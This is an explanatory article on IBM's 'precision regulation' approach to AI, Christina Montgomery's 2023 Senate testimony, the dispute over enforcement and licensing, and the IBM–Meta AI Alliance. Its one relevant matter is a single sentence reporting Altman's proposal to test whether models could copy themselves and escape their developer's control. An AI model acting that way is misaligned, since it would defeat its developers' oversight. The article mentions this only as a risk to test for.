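# IBM's position on AI regulation: precision regulation, the 2023 Senate testimony and the AI Alliance

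## What is precision regulation?

Precision regulation is IBM's name for regulating particular uses of artificial intelligence, such as deciding who gets a loan, rather than the technology itself. The rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. IBM has argued for this approach since January 2020. Christina Montgomery, then the company's chief privacy and trust officer, made the case for it to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified alongside her, and both wanted a new agency and some form of licence or safety review. In December 2023 IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models, which anyone can run by downloading their weights, the learned numbers that make them work.

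In 2023, IBM sold its AI to other organisations. Montgomery (2023) told the senators in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* that IBM was "not a consumer-facing company" and that its clients used its tools to run supply chains, modernise electricity grids and protect financial networks from fraud. On 9 May, a week before the hearing, IBM (2023) announced watsonx, a platform on which businesses train, adapt and run AI models. These include foundation models, also known as general-purpose models because each has many uses. One part, watsonx.governance, was a compliance product that would document a client's models and detect bias and "drift", the tendency of a model's results to change over time.

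In a post on the company's community site, IBM's Lindsey Sample linked to Montgomery's testimony and told readers that watsonx.governance could handle the transparency, explainability, bias and risk management that Montgomery had stressed. Sample added that many state and local governments were developing their own AI rules. A law that requires companies to document and test their AI gives them a reason to buy software that helps them do it, so IBM stood to gain from the kind of duties it proposed. Three years later, Ashoori and Byrd (2026) were still promoting IBM's governance business by pointing to the pressure on companies to comply with new regulations, in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*. This commercial interest doesn't make IBM's proposals wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at which duties IBM favoured and how it wanted governments to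 impose them.

### The 2020 paper

Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc set out the framework in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper for the IBM Policy Lab. They directed the lab, IBM's new policy forum, from Washington and Brussels. IBM published the paper in January 2020, in time for the World Economic Forum at Davos. The European Commission was then preparing AI legislation, and the White House had just issued its own guidelines. The heads of Microsoft and Google were also calling for regulation, according to TechTarget's *IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*.

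Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, explained the motive in *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020). If companies refused all rules or simply waited, he said, governments would probably react to some scandal with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". He also thought complying with standards could become a selling point and perhaps lower a company's legal liability. Brody and Carville described the aim as a consensus on rules stricter than industry alone might produce and looser than governments might impose.

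Hagemann and Leclerc base the framework on three pillars. Accountability should match both the risk of an application and the role of the organisation behind it. Transparency means people can find out where a system is used, how it works there and why it reaches its results. Companies should establish fairness and security by testing for bias before release and during use.

In 2020, Hagemann and Leclerc distinguished "providers", who contribute research, tools and APIs (interfaces through which one program calls on another), from "owners", who train, manage, operate or own the models in commercial use. Most later writing on AI law instead distinguishes the developer, who builds an AI system, from the deployer, who puts it to use. These categories do not match the earlier ones. For example, a bank that trains a credit model with a vendor's tools is an owner in Hagemann and Leclerc's terms,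 but both developer and deployer in the later terms. Hagemann and Leclerc divide responsibility according to control, arguing that it should go to whoever is better placed to prevent the harm in question.

The level of risk depends on how much harm the intended use could do, how far the system runs without human involvement, and how heavily the end user relies on it. Each company makes this initial assessment for itself. The result determines how demanding five duties become:

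1. **Lead ethics official.** Providers and owners appoint a person who answers for trustworthy AI, including internal guidance and compliance.
2. **Rules scaled to risk.** A cursory appraisal will do for some low-risk uses. For high-risk uses the company makes a detailed assessment, documents it, keeps it for a minimum period and makes it open to audit.
3. **Disclosure.** Companies make the purpose of an AI system clear to consumers and businesses. They need not reveal source code or other trade secrets.
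4. **Explanation.** Where a system makes or recommends decisions that could matter greatly to a person, the company must be able to account for how and why it reached a result. That requires audit trails for input and training data.
5. **Bias testing.** Companies test for fairness, robustness and security before sale or deployment and afterwards, and fix what they find. Owners also answer for compliance with existing law on discrimination, consumer protection, employment and the like.

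Hagemann and Leclerc wanted governments to support these duties mostly indirectly. They proposed that governments call on existing standards bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and CENELEC in Europe, to agree on definitions and benchmarks. Governments would also help pay for testbeds, controlled settings in which academics, companies and affected communities work out how to measure accuracy or fairness. They would reward firms that voluntarily adopted recognised standards, possibly with a "safe harbor", protection from liability that would vary with how fully the firm certified to those standards. Hagemann and Leclerc thought good bias testing needed no "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements".

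IBM's press release, which survives in MC Press Online's *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*, proposed "co-regulation" for higher-risk uses, in which companies do the testing and government makes spot checks. The paper contains no spot checks. They matter because of the safe harbor, which gives the firm legal protection and so leaves more of the loss with the victim if a certified system harms someone. That exchange is fair only if the standard prevents enough harm, and without outside inspection, only the firm would be in a good position to know whether it does.

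### The poll

Alongside the paper, IBM published a survey that the polling company Morning Consult conducted for it. Morning Consult questioned 3,259 adults online between 8 and 13 January 2020 in the United States, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (Morning Consult, 2020) reports that 62% of American and 70% of European respondents preferred precision regulation, while 7% and 9% preferred the alternative, "broad regulation".

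The sample is respectable, with margins of error of three points for the United States and two for Europe, but the question is flawed. Respondents chose between two descriptions of technology regulation in general, with no mention of AI. Precision regulation was an approach that "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology", and broad regulation was one that "bans the use of the entire technology". Hardly anyone was proposing such a ban, and respondents could not choose licences, safety reviews before release, or general duties on developers. Even with such a lopsided choice, 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans did not know which they preferred. The headline figures are good evidence that few people want to outlaw whole technologies, but very little evidence of how people would weigh IBM's framework against the actual alternatives.

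Other answers in the survey are more useful because respondents judged IBM's specific proposals one at a time. Among Americans, 65% supported testing AI systems for fairness and security before and after deployment, and 57% supported a designated official. Among Europeans, the figures were 74% and 70%. Morning Consult did not mention costs in these questions, so the support may be shallow. In YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), half of the US adults who rated the AI industry wanted it much more regulated, and another 21% wanted it somewhat more regulated. That survey came five years later and asked about the amount of regulation, not its design, but it is a reason not to read support for "precision" as support for light rules.

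### A lender and a restaurant chatbot

Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with systems that support decisions on credit, housing or employment. Suppose a lender uses a vendor's tools to train a credit-scoring model on its own loan records. Under the 2020 duties, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the owner. A wrong score can prevent someone from getting a home, the lender may reject weak applications automatically, and its staff rely on the score when they review a case, so all three factors raise the risk. A small company's restaurant chatbot would work with no human involvement, but a bad suggestion would lead only to a disappointing meal, and the user could easily look elsewhere.

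| Duty | Credit scoring | Restaurant chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics official | Lender and vendor each appoint one | The company appoints one too |
| Risk assessment | Detailed, documented, open to audit, kept on file | A brief appraisal |
| Disclosure | The lender tells applicants that it uses AI and for what purpose | Possibly none |
| Explanation | The lender can account for a refusal and keeps audit trails for its data | None, since little is at stake for the user |
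| Bias testing | Lender and vendor test before release; the lender keeps retesting and answers for compliance with discrimination law | Light testing in proportion to the risk |

Most of the difference comes from assessment, explanation and repeated testing, which take staff time for as long as the bank uses the system. The duty to appoint an ethics official is the exception. It could be a greater burden for the chatbot company than for the bank, because Hagemann and Leclerc make no exemption for small firms.

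The ratings also change with the use. If the same chatbot starts telling diners with nut allergies which dishes are safe, a wrong answer could kill someone. The company would then have to do a full assessment and probably explain the chatbot's advice, even though the underlying model had not changed. A regulator that looked only at the model would miss the new risk, which is the best argument for IBM's approach.

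### The 2023 restatement

Montgomery made the same argument to the Senate by comparing AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for desks and airplanes depend mainly on what those products are for, not on the wrench. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and said it would be "a serious error" to abandon that approach for generative AI, which produces text and images. Critics dispute that the comparison fits general-purpose models.

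Montgomery's framework had four elements: different rules for different risks, clearly defined risks, transparency, and "showing the impact". Much of this repeats the 2020 paper, but she asked for more binding law than Hagemann and Leclerc had.

Under IBM's 2020 proposal, each company would rate the risk of its own system. In her 2023 Senate testimony, Montgomery instead called for clear guidance on which end uses or categories of activity are inherently high-risk, so that developers and deployers would know which requirements applied to a tool. A lender, for example, could no longer decide for itself that its credit model was low-risk.

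The change is sharper on disclosure. Hagemann and Leclerc had limited it to a system's purpose and ruled out revealing trade secrets. Montgomery said the law should require developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model and how it performs, as well as the data they used to train it. The two positions are compatible if a summary is enough. Montgomery's example was IBM's AI FactSheets, which she likened to nutrition labels, and a nutrition label lists ingredients without revealing the recipe. But she did not specify how much detail the law should demand, and a full list of training data could easily include what a developer regards as a trade secret. The duty also fits the name "precision regulation" awkwardly, because it applies to a model's developer regardless of how the model is later used.

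Montgomery also wanted the law to require impact assessments for higher-risk uses. An impact assessment is a documented test of how an AI system performs and whom it could harm. Companies would have to carry one out, including tests for bias, and attest that they had done so. The 2020 paper had already recommended detailed assessments, but the legal obligation was new. IBM had previously preferred to encourage bias testing through standards and incentives.

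The written testimony drops the safe harbor and the duty to explain individual decisions. Under its four elements, a rejected loan applicant would learn that AI was involved and whether a person was available to talk to, but not necessarily why the loan was refused. The testimony keeps the ethics official in a separate passage on business, where Montgomery said companies "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance. It does not specify which agency would enforce any of this, a point the senators pressed at the hearing.

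### The AI Ethics Board and facial recognition

Montgomery cited IBM's AI Ethics Board as evidence that the company follows its own advice. The World Economic Forum's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021) traces the board to 2015, when Francesca Rossi joined IBM to work on AI ethics and gathered 40 colleagues to study the subject. The group's first paper committed IBM to creating such a board, and IBM (2024) dates the board's formation to 2019. Rossi and Montgomery co-chaired it. Montgomery has since left for General Motors, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025). IBM now calls the board the Responsible Technology Board.

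Employees in the business units, known as "focal points", first review a proposed use of AI. They examine what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could use it for a second, harmful purpose. They deal with the risks they can and send other projects to the board, which answers to a committee of IBM's most senior leaders. This process closely follows the first two duties of the 2020 paper. The board's work also helps IBM's business, since a catalogue of more than 60 AI risks that grew out of it is now part of watsonx.governance. In its review of the board's first five years, IBM gives no count of projects that the board stopped or changed.

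Montgomery gave one example, saying the board was central to IBM's decision to withdraw its general-purpose facial recognition and analysis products. Chief executive Arvind Krishna announced that decision to Congress in June 2020 and said IBM opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

In 2023, however, IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office for a national biometrics platform. The journalist Mark Wilding found in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that later stages of the project would let immigration and police officers match a photograph against a database of faces. In September 2020, IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Imtiaz Mufti, an IBM spokesman, denied any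 conflict, saying that the platform helps officers identify suspects and cannot take in video, which scanning a crowd would typically require. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no use of one-to-many matching is compatible with human rights law.

Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* pointed out that IBM's policy paper did not specifically define "general purpose", which leaves IBM to decide what its pledge covers. Mufti's defence is at least consistent with precision regulation, under which a company may supply a technology for one purpose and refuse it for another. Yet Montgomery had told the Senate that law enforcement investigations raise particularly high concern. The 2020 withdrawal is real evidence that IBM gave up a line of products, but much weaker evidence that the board can hold the company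 back when a large contract is on offer.

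## What did IBM tell the Senate about who should enforce the rules?

Montgomery testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, shows that senators of both parties repeatedly brought up social media, which they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time. Several criticised Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. They did not want to repeat the mistake with AI, and they pressed the witnesses on who would enforce any new rules.

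Altman, Marcus and Montgomery all asked for regulation, but they gave different answers on enforcement:

| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Yes | Yes, at cabinet level | "I don't think so", softened later |
| Licence or review | Licence for models above a capability threshold | Safety review before wide release | Licences for "some of them, potentially" |
| Pause | No pause by the calendar | Hold back mass release until the developer shows it is safe | Doubted that it was practical |
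| Lawsuits | Thought people could already sue; welcomed clearer laws | Useful, but too slow for many harms | Agreed that a duty of care fits a right to sue |

### Licences, safety reviews and a pause

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs government permission to build or release certain models. Altman told Senator John Kennedy that he would create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences if necessary. He also proposed that models pass safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control, and that independent experts audit the results.

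The threshold is hard to set. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where it should lie, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define it by what a model can do, such as influencing people's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create novel biological agents. The first test is easy to meet, since a model that writes good advertising already influences people. That test could easily cover the start-ups and open-source developers that Altman said he wanted to leave alone.

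Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organisation because he thought the risks were too many, and the technology too fast-moving, for existing agencies to handle separately. He proposed a process like the Food and Drug Administration's. A developer would make a "safety case", an argument that its system's benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would examine it before wide release. The agency would continue to monitor products after release and could recall them. Marcus was most worried about systems that reach something like 100 million people without any external review. His proposal therefore depended on the scale of release as well as the model's abilities, whereas Montgomery wanted oversight to depend on how AI is used.

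Both men saw dangers in a new agency. Altman said it could slow American companies while China advanced, or impose costs that smaller firms, unlike OpenAI, could not bear. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms it is supposed to control.

Hawley also asked about a recent open letter that called for a six-month moratorium on systems more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but told Hawley that he would rather delay deployment than research. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he thought safety standards should determine when a company stops. Montgomery said companies should use the time to prioritise ethics and responsible technology. When Hawley asked whether a pause would help them do that, she replied that she was "not sure how practical it is to pause". Senator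 Cory Booker said nobody would pause, because there was no institution that could force them to.

### Montgomery's answers on a new agency

Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, where a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a plant. He asked each witness whether an agency was the simplest and most effective way to oversee AI. Altman and Marcus agreed at once. Montgomery said she had "some nuances" and wanted to build on what was already in place. When Graham asked whether an agency should regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so."

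Graham then asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools. Montgomery answered "some of them, potentially, yes" and started to say that Congress must first define the risks, but he cut her off. She probably had high-risk uses in mind, which would fit precision regulation, since a government can license a medical device that contains AI without licensing the model inside it. But Graham had asked about producing the tool, so taken literally, she accepted licences for some developers, which IBM later opposed.

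A bigger problem was that IBM's route also depended on new legislation, as Montgomery's exchange with Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, showed. She argued that Congress should not delay action on present risks while it set up an agency, because existing regulators had made clear that they could act in their own fields. Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, saying "Absolutely" and then "Correct." More money would help a regulator that already has authority over a use of AI, but one without that authority would have to wait for Congress, so IBM's route might not have been much faster than creating an agency.

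Montgomery also did not name an enforcer when Kennedy questioned her. He asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day", and she called for disclosure and for continuous governance of models. When he asked "Governance by whom?", she mentioned technology governance, organisational governance and rules, but did not name an agency.

Booker came closest to changing Montgomery's answer. He pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, including one for emissions and another for road safety, and asked if she could imagine needing a specialised, nimble agency for AI alongside existing regulators. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she said. He then asked, for the record, whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency. She said she would encourage Congress to make sure it had the skills and resources to impose requirements on uses of AI and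 to understand emerging risks, and added, "So, yes." She had conceded that a specialised agency could be needed, but existing regulators could also do the tasks she described. Senator Peter Welch, who spoke next, still counted only two of the three witnesses in favour of an agency.

Montgomery made IBM's preference clear the following week in The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*. Congress, she wrote, should make "every agency an AI agency". She argued that a new AI regulator would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which already regulates cars, should oversee the AI that drives them. A new agency would also take years to create, add red tape, complicate overlaps between regulators and be as short of money as existing agencies.

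She also answered part of Coons's objection. She said Congress should give agencies the resources to hire AI experts and let the agencies work with businesses and universities. It should also charter an "AI Center of Competence" to advise agencies and keep their knowledge current, but not to regulate anyone. She also wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law or a separate AI law. Under that law, a company could let AI influence a consequential decision about a person only if it disclosed that it was using AI and gave basic information on how the model was trained, how it works and how it performs in bias tests.

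The argument from expertise is strong for uses such as lending or driving. A bank supervisor who has spent years examining loans is better placed to judge a credit model than a new agency that has never examined one. The argument is much weaker for the dangers that Altman wanted to test for. Knowledge of railways does not help anyone find out whether a general-purpose model can assist in making a biological weapon, and Montgomery's centre would have had the relevant experts but no power to stop a release. The argument from cost is also limited, because existing agencies would need money and scientific expertise as much as new ones would. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, had warned at the hearing that companies would "run circles around" even ten new agencies that lacked them.

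Montgomery wrote that her reasons were practical and had nothing to do with "corporate self-interest". Still, the arrangement suited IBM because it would have spared the company a regulator of its own, and many of IBM's clients were banks and other regulated businesses that already dealt with these agencies.

### Who could sue?

Besides regulators, people harmed by a product can help enforce the rules by suing the company. IBM's statements about such lawsuits are harder to reconcile with each other.

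Graham described a mother who complains to a social media company three times that its app is helping others bully her child. The company does nothing, the child dies, and Section 230 prevents the mother from suing. He asked the witnesses whether they wanted liability when people are harmed. Montgomery said yes, and that IBM had been advocating "to condition liability on a reasonable care standard". A few minutes later she clarified that she meant a standard within Section 230, under which a platform would keep its legal protection only if it had taken reasonable care to prevent harm. This would be a real restriction on platforms, and Montgomery pointed out that IBM was not a platform.

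Hawley then proposed letting people sue AI companies, because he said agencies usually come to serve the industries they watch. He suggested that Congress create a private right of action, which lets harmed individuals sue under a law themselves, and allow class actions. Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI under other laws. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that current law has gaps, for instance where someone produces misinformation in bulk, but he did not want to rule out lawsuits.

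Before Montgomery could answer, Blumenthal said that the duty of care she had proposed was compatible with Hawley's idea of letting individuals sue. "Yes, that's exactly right," Montgomery replied. She added that AI is "not a shield" and that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring because it relied too much on an AI tool is already responsible, just as if a person had made the decision.

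IBM took a different position three weeks later, on 5 June. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) answered written questions from Blumenthal and from Richard Durbin, the chairman of the full committee. She listed safeguards that mostly followed her testimony and added two points about enforcement. IBM wanted federal preemption, meaning that a national law would override state laws "addressing similar concerns". It also wanted enforcement through agencies with technical expertise "rather than through a private right of action".

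Durbin had also asked whether AI needed a new liability framework, as Altman had suggested. Montgomery said it did not. She said an AI system might occasionally cause a new type of harm that required a fresh look at who should pay, but courts would mostly resolve these questions under existing common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. She also rejected Section 230 protection for AI and said IBM supported wider reform of the provision. This was a useful commitment because Marcus had told the senators that nobody knew whether Section 230 covered generative AI. The same year, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, called for AI companies to be accountable and not immune from liability.

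On the reading most favourable to IBM, the company accepted lawsuits under existing law, such as those for negligence or discrimination in lending, and wanted no immunity from them. It opposed creating a new right to sue in an AI statute and preferred to leave enforcement of the new duties, such as impact assessments, to regulators. On this reading, Montgomery was endorsing the duty of care when she said "exactly right", and her example of a lender that already answers for discrimination showed which lawsuits she meant. Krishna's statement is also consistent with this reading.

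This position is coherent and is probably the one IBM held. But it is not fully consistent with her answer at the hearing, which was about the new federal right of action that Hawley had just described. The written answers withdrew her agreement without acknowledging that she had given it.

If a lender's AI system rejects a loan application, the applicant can sue under existing law if she can show discrimination. But if the lender never carried out the impact assessment that IBM wanted the law to require, she would have to rely on a regulator to act. Montgomery had agreed with Coons that regulators lacked resources and powers, so IBM's case against private lawsuits depends on whether agencies could enforce the rules well enough to replace them.

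Preemption adds another difficulty because negligence law in the United States is mostly state law. A federal statute that overrode all state law on "similar concerns" could displace part of the common law that Montgomery said would settle liability. A carefully written statute could override only the states' AI rules and leave ordinary negligence claims alone. IBM did not specify in the written answers which it wanted.

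### IBM's position since 2023

In 2023 IBM offered a bargain in which a federal law would preempt state rules but impose duties of its own. By October 2025 it was putting less emphasis on those duties. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna repeated that there should be federal legislation and said he was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's attempt at a moratorium on state AI laws had failed. But when the interviewers asked which rules the federal government should impose, he named none. He said anyone who "tries to purposefully misuse AI" would already be violating laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance.

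Axios condensed the interview, so he may have said more, but laws against deliberate misuse would not cover much of what Montgomery had worried about in 2023. For example, a lender whose model rejects qualified applicants because of flawed training data usually has not set out to cheat anyone. Discrimination law may still apply, but an impact assessment was meant to find the flaw before it did harm.

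Krishna again pointed to existing regulators in May 2026. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said that banking regulators had never treated AI as a different technology and had always meant to regulate its use in payments or customer service, and that the same applied in healthcare and telecoms. By then the government was also examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. Krishna did not object. He said a judgement "within a few days or a few weeks" would serve everybody well, provided the process did not become a "bloated bureaucracy". Such a review is much lighter than Altman's licence, but it goes beyond the rules on uses that Montgomery had asked for, because it examines the model itself, whatever a customer later does with it.

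IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, who had directed the National Economic Council under Donald Trump, was less accommodating in September. According to Scott (2026), in *AI Agents And Record Valuations Fuel Market Rally*, Cohn called a patchwork of 50 different state rules "a disaster" and said the United States should regulate the outcomes of AI, not AI itself. In his view, the regulators of finance, pharmaceuticals and aviation were already equipped to govern AI products in their sectors. Montgomery also wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their sectors, but she had agreed in 2023 that they were not adequately equipped and had asked Congress to help them. Scott summarizes Cohn's remarks only briefly and mentions no such request.

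### Federal preemption at the end of 2026

State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted just under 150, according to a count cited in a Fortune commentary (2026). A company that operates nationally has to keep track of all of them, which is the best practical argument for a single federal law.

Congress has not provided one. After Cruz's moratorium failed, Republicans tried again in November 2025 to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). President Trump then turned to an executive order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that such an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action" (Fortune, 2025). The states kept working on AI regulation, and in June 2026 they were looking at how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI and what developers must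 do to prevent a catastrophe (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

Two bipartisan proposals followed that summer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The plan would also do less for IBM's clients than the word "preemption" suggests, because an override limited to development could leave in place state laws on how employers use AI.

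In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would set national standards for developers of the most advanced models, including independent audits and reporting of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Like IBM, its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork, but they would do so by regulating developers according to their size and the power of their models.

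Neither proposal passed before the midterm elections. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Trump had dismissed calls for regulation that month, saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

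Democrats then won both chambers, and their senators began debating how to set up AI safeguards quickly in the next Congress, as Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would resemble the organisation Marcus proposed in 2023. Hawley and Blumenthal are still working together, and in September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender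 (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. If Congress overrides the states, it will probably also impose duties on developers, including some that IBM's framework was meant to avoid.

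## Why does IBM back open models and oppose licensing?

IBM has opposed licensing more plainly than any other duty a government might place on developers. Montgomery had told Graham that some AI tools might need a licence, but Krishna wrote in an article the same year, "We should not create a licensing regime for AI." IBM has kept that position. In April 2025 the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune (2025) reported an IBM official making the same case in almost the same words.

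### Krishna's case against licensing

Krishna gave the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A licence adds costs that a developer must pay before it can release a model.
2. Large companies can bear those costs.
3. Small companies and open-source developers, who let others use and modify their work freely, cannot.
4. Licensing would therefore "cement the market power of a few players".

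The first two steps are sound. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, whatever the size of the model. That adds 0.5% to the budget of a company spending $1 billion on training, but 50% to the budget of a start-up spending $10 million. But the same arithmetic applies to IBM's own proposals, since impact assessments and ethics officials also cost small firms money. A licence is worse for a small firm mainly because it also brings delay and the risk of refusal.

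Altman's capability threshold would avoid the third step by exempting smaller companies and open-source projects, so the start-up in the example would never have to apply for a license. If regulators could keep the threshold where Altman wanted it, Krishna's argument would fail for most of the developers he was worried about.

Altman's licensing threshold probably could not both spare open projects and control dangerous abilities for long. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, reported in autumn 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by only two to five months. If regulators fix the threshold at a dangerous level of capability, open projects will soon cross it. If they keep raising it so that only the leaders need a licence, they stop controlling abilities they considered dangerous a few months earlier.

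Krishna could have made a stronger argument against licensing that has little to do with cost. If an agency revoked a licence or recalled a model, as Altman and Marcus had proposed, a company that runs the model on its own servers could comply by switching it off. A developer that had published the weights could not, because other people would have copies. A licence with such conditions would rule out open release even for a company as rich as Meta. How dangerous the model is determines whether that is a defect of licensing or a good reason for it.

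Krishna also cited computer chips as a precedent, writing that governments have never licensed their invention and instead regulate when, where and how people use them. But in October 2022 the US government began to require licences for exporting chips above certain performance levels to China. Those rules depend partly on what a chip can do and apply before any buyer has used it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a licence to publish a powerful model's weights, since publication makes them available in every country at once.

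Some people with no product to sell share Krishna's doubts about licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, yet concluded that AI needs enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator. So even if Krishna's four steps are all correct, they do not support IBM's separate claim that existing agencies are enough. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he and three other technology executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift.

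### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. They included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, CERN, NASA, many universities and IBM's software subsidiary Red Hat. In its launch statement, the AI Alliance promised safety benchmarks and tools, open foundation models, software for a wider range of AI chips, and support for training and research. It also planned to teach the public and policymakers about "precision regulation for AI", which was IBM's own policy.

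OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were absent from the Alliance, as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023) noted, and so was Nvidia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sold access to closed models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. Nvidia had less reason to object to open models, which run on its chips, but the Alliance's plan to promote other chips would have helped its competitors. In July 2026, however, Nvidia launched a separate Open Secure AI Alliance to build open security tools, with IBM and Microsoft among its members. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join, according to *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026).

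The AI Alliance has grown to 205 organisations in 29 countries, with more than 30 open projects, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to a July 2026 briefing. Its products include SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry, and GEO-Bench-2, a benchmark for models that work with geographic data.

The AI Alliance's most ambitious project is Tapestry, which began in April 2026. Organisations in different countries train a shared model on their own data and exchange only the weights, so no one has to hand over sensitive records. The *Project Tapestry* page gives the first results, from 1 September. Four sites, run with partners in India and Australia, trained models together this way. When they merged their weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had better hardware,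 finished first and gained little from the Australian one. An attempt to adapt a model to local culture changed its answers to surveys of values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

Tapestry deserves credit for publishing the failures, but it is a long way from competing with OpenAI or Google. The plan for the end of 2026 was a small model built from scratch. The project would attempt a leading model in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the Alliance can find the computing power, data and money.

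#### Governance and money

When the AI Alliance launched, its organisers had not decided how to run it. Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research, said it might become a non-profit, according to Weiss (2023). In June 2025 it became two non-profits, a research and education lab and a trade association that can lobby, according to the AI Alliance (2025). IBM's Anthony Annunziata and an unnamed representative of Meta were to co-chair both boards.

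Companies fund the association through membership fees. The highest tier comes with a seat on the committee that steers policy, and some of the money goes to lobbying. In its appeal for members, the AI Alliance warns of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models". It hopes to raise more than $100 million across both bodies for open data, models and agents.

Meta's role in the AI Alliance has become unclear. In April 2026 the Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta's seat on each board. By late November the page listed five members on the lab's board, none from Meta or IBM. One was Yann LeCun, the Alliance's chief science adviser, who had left Meta to start his own company. The association still counts both founders, Meta and IBM, as members. IBM remains visibly active. A researcher at its Zurich laboratory leads the Alliance's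 European work, and in November IBM helped publish a design for Indian AI infrastructure through the group.

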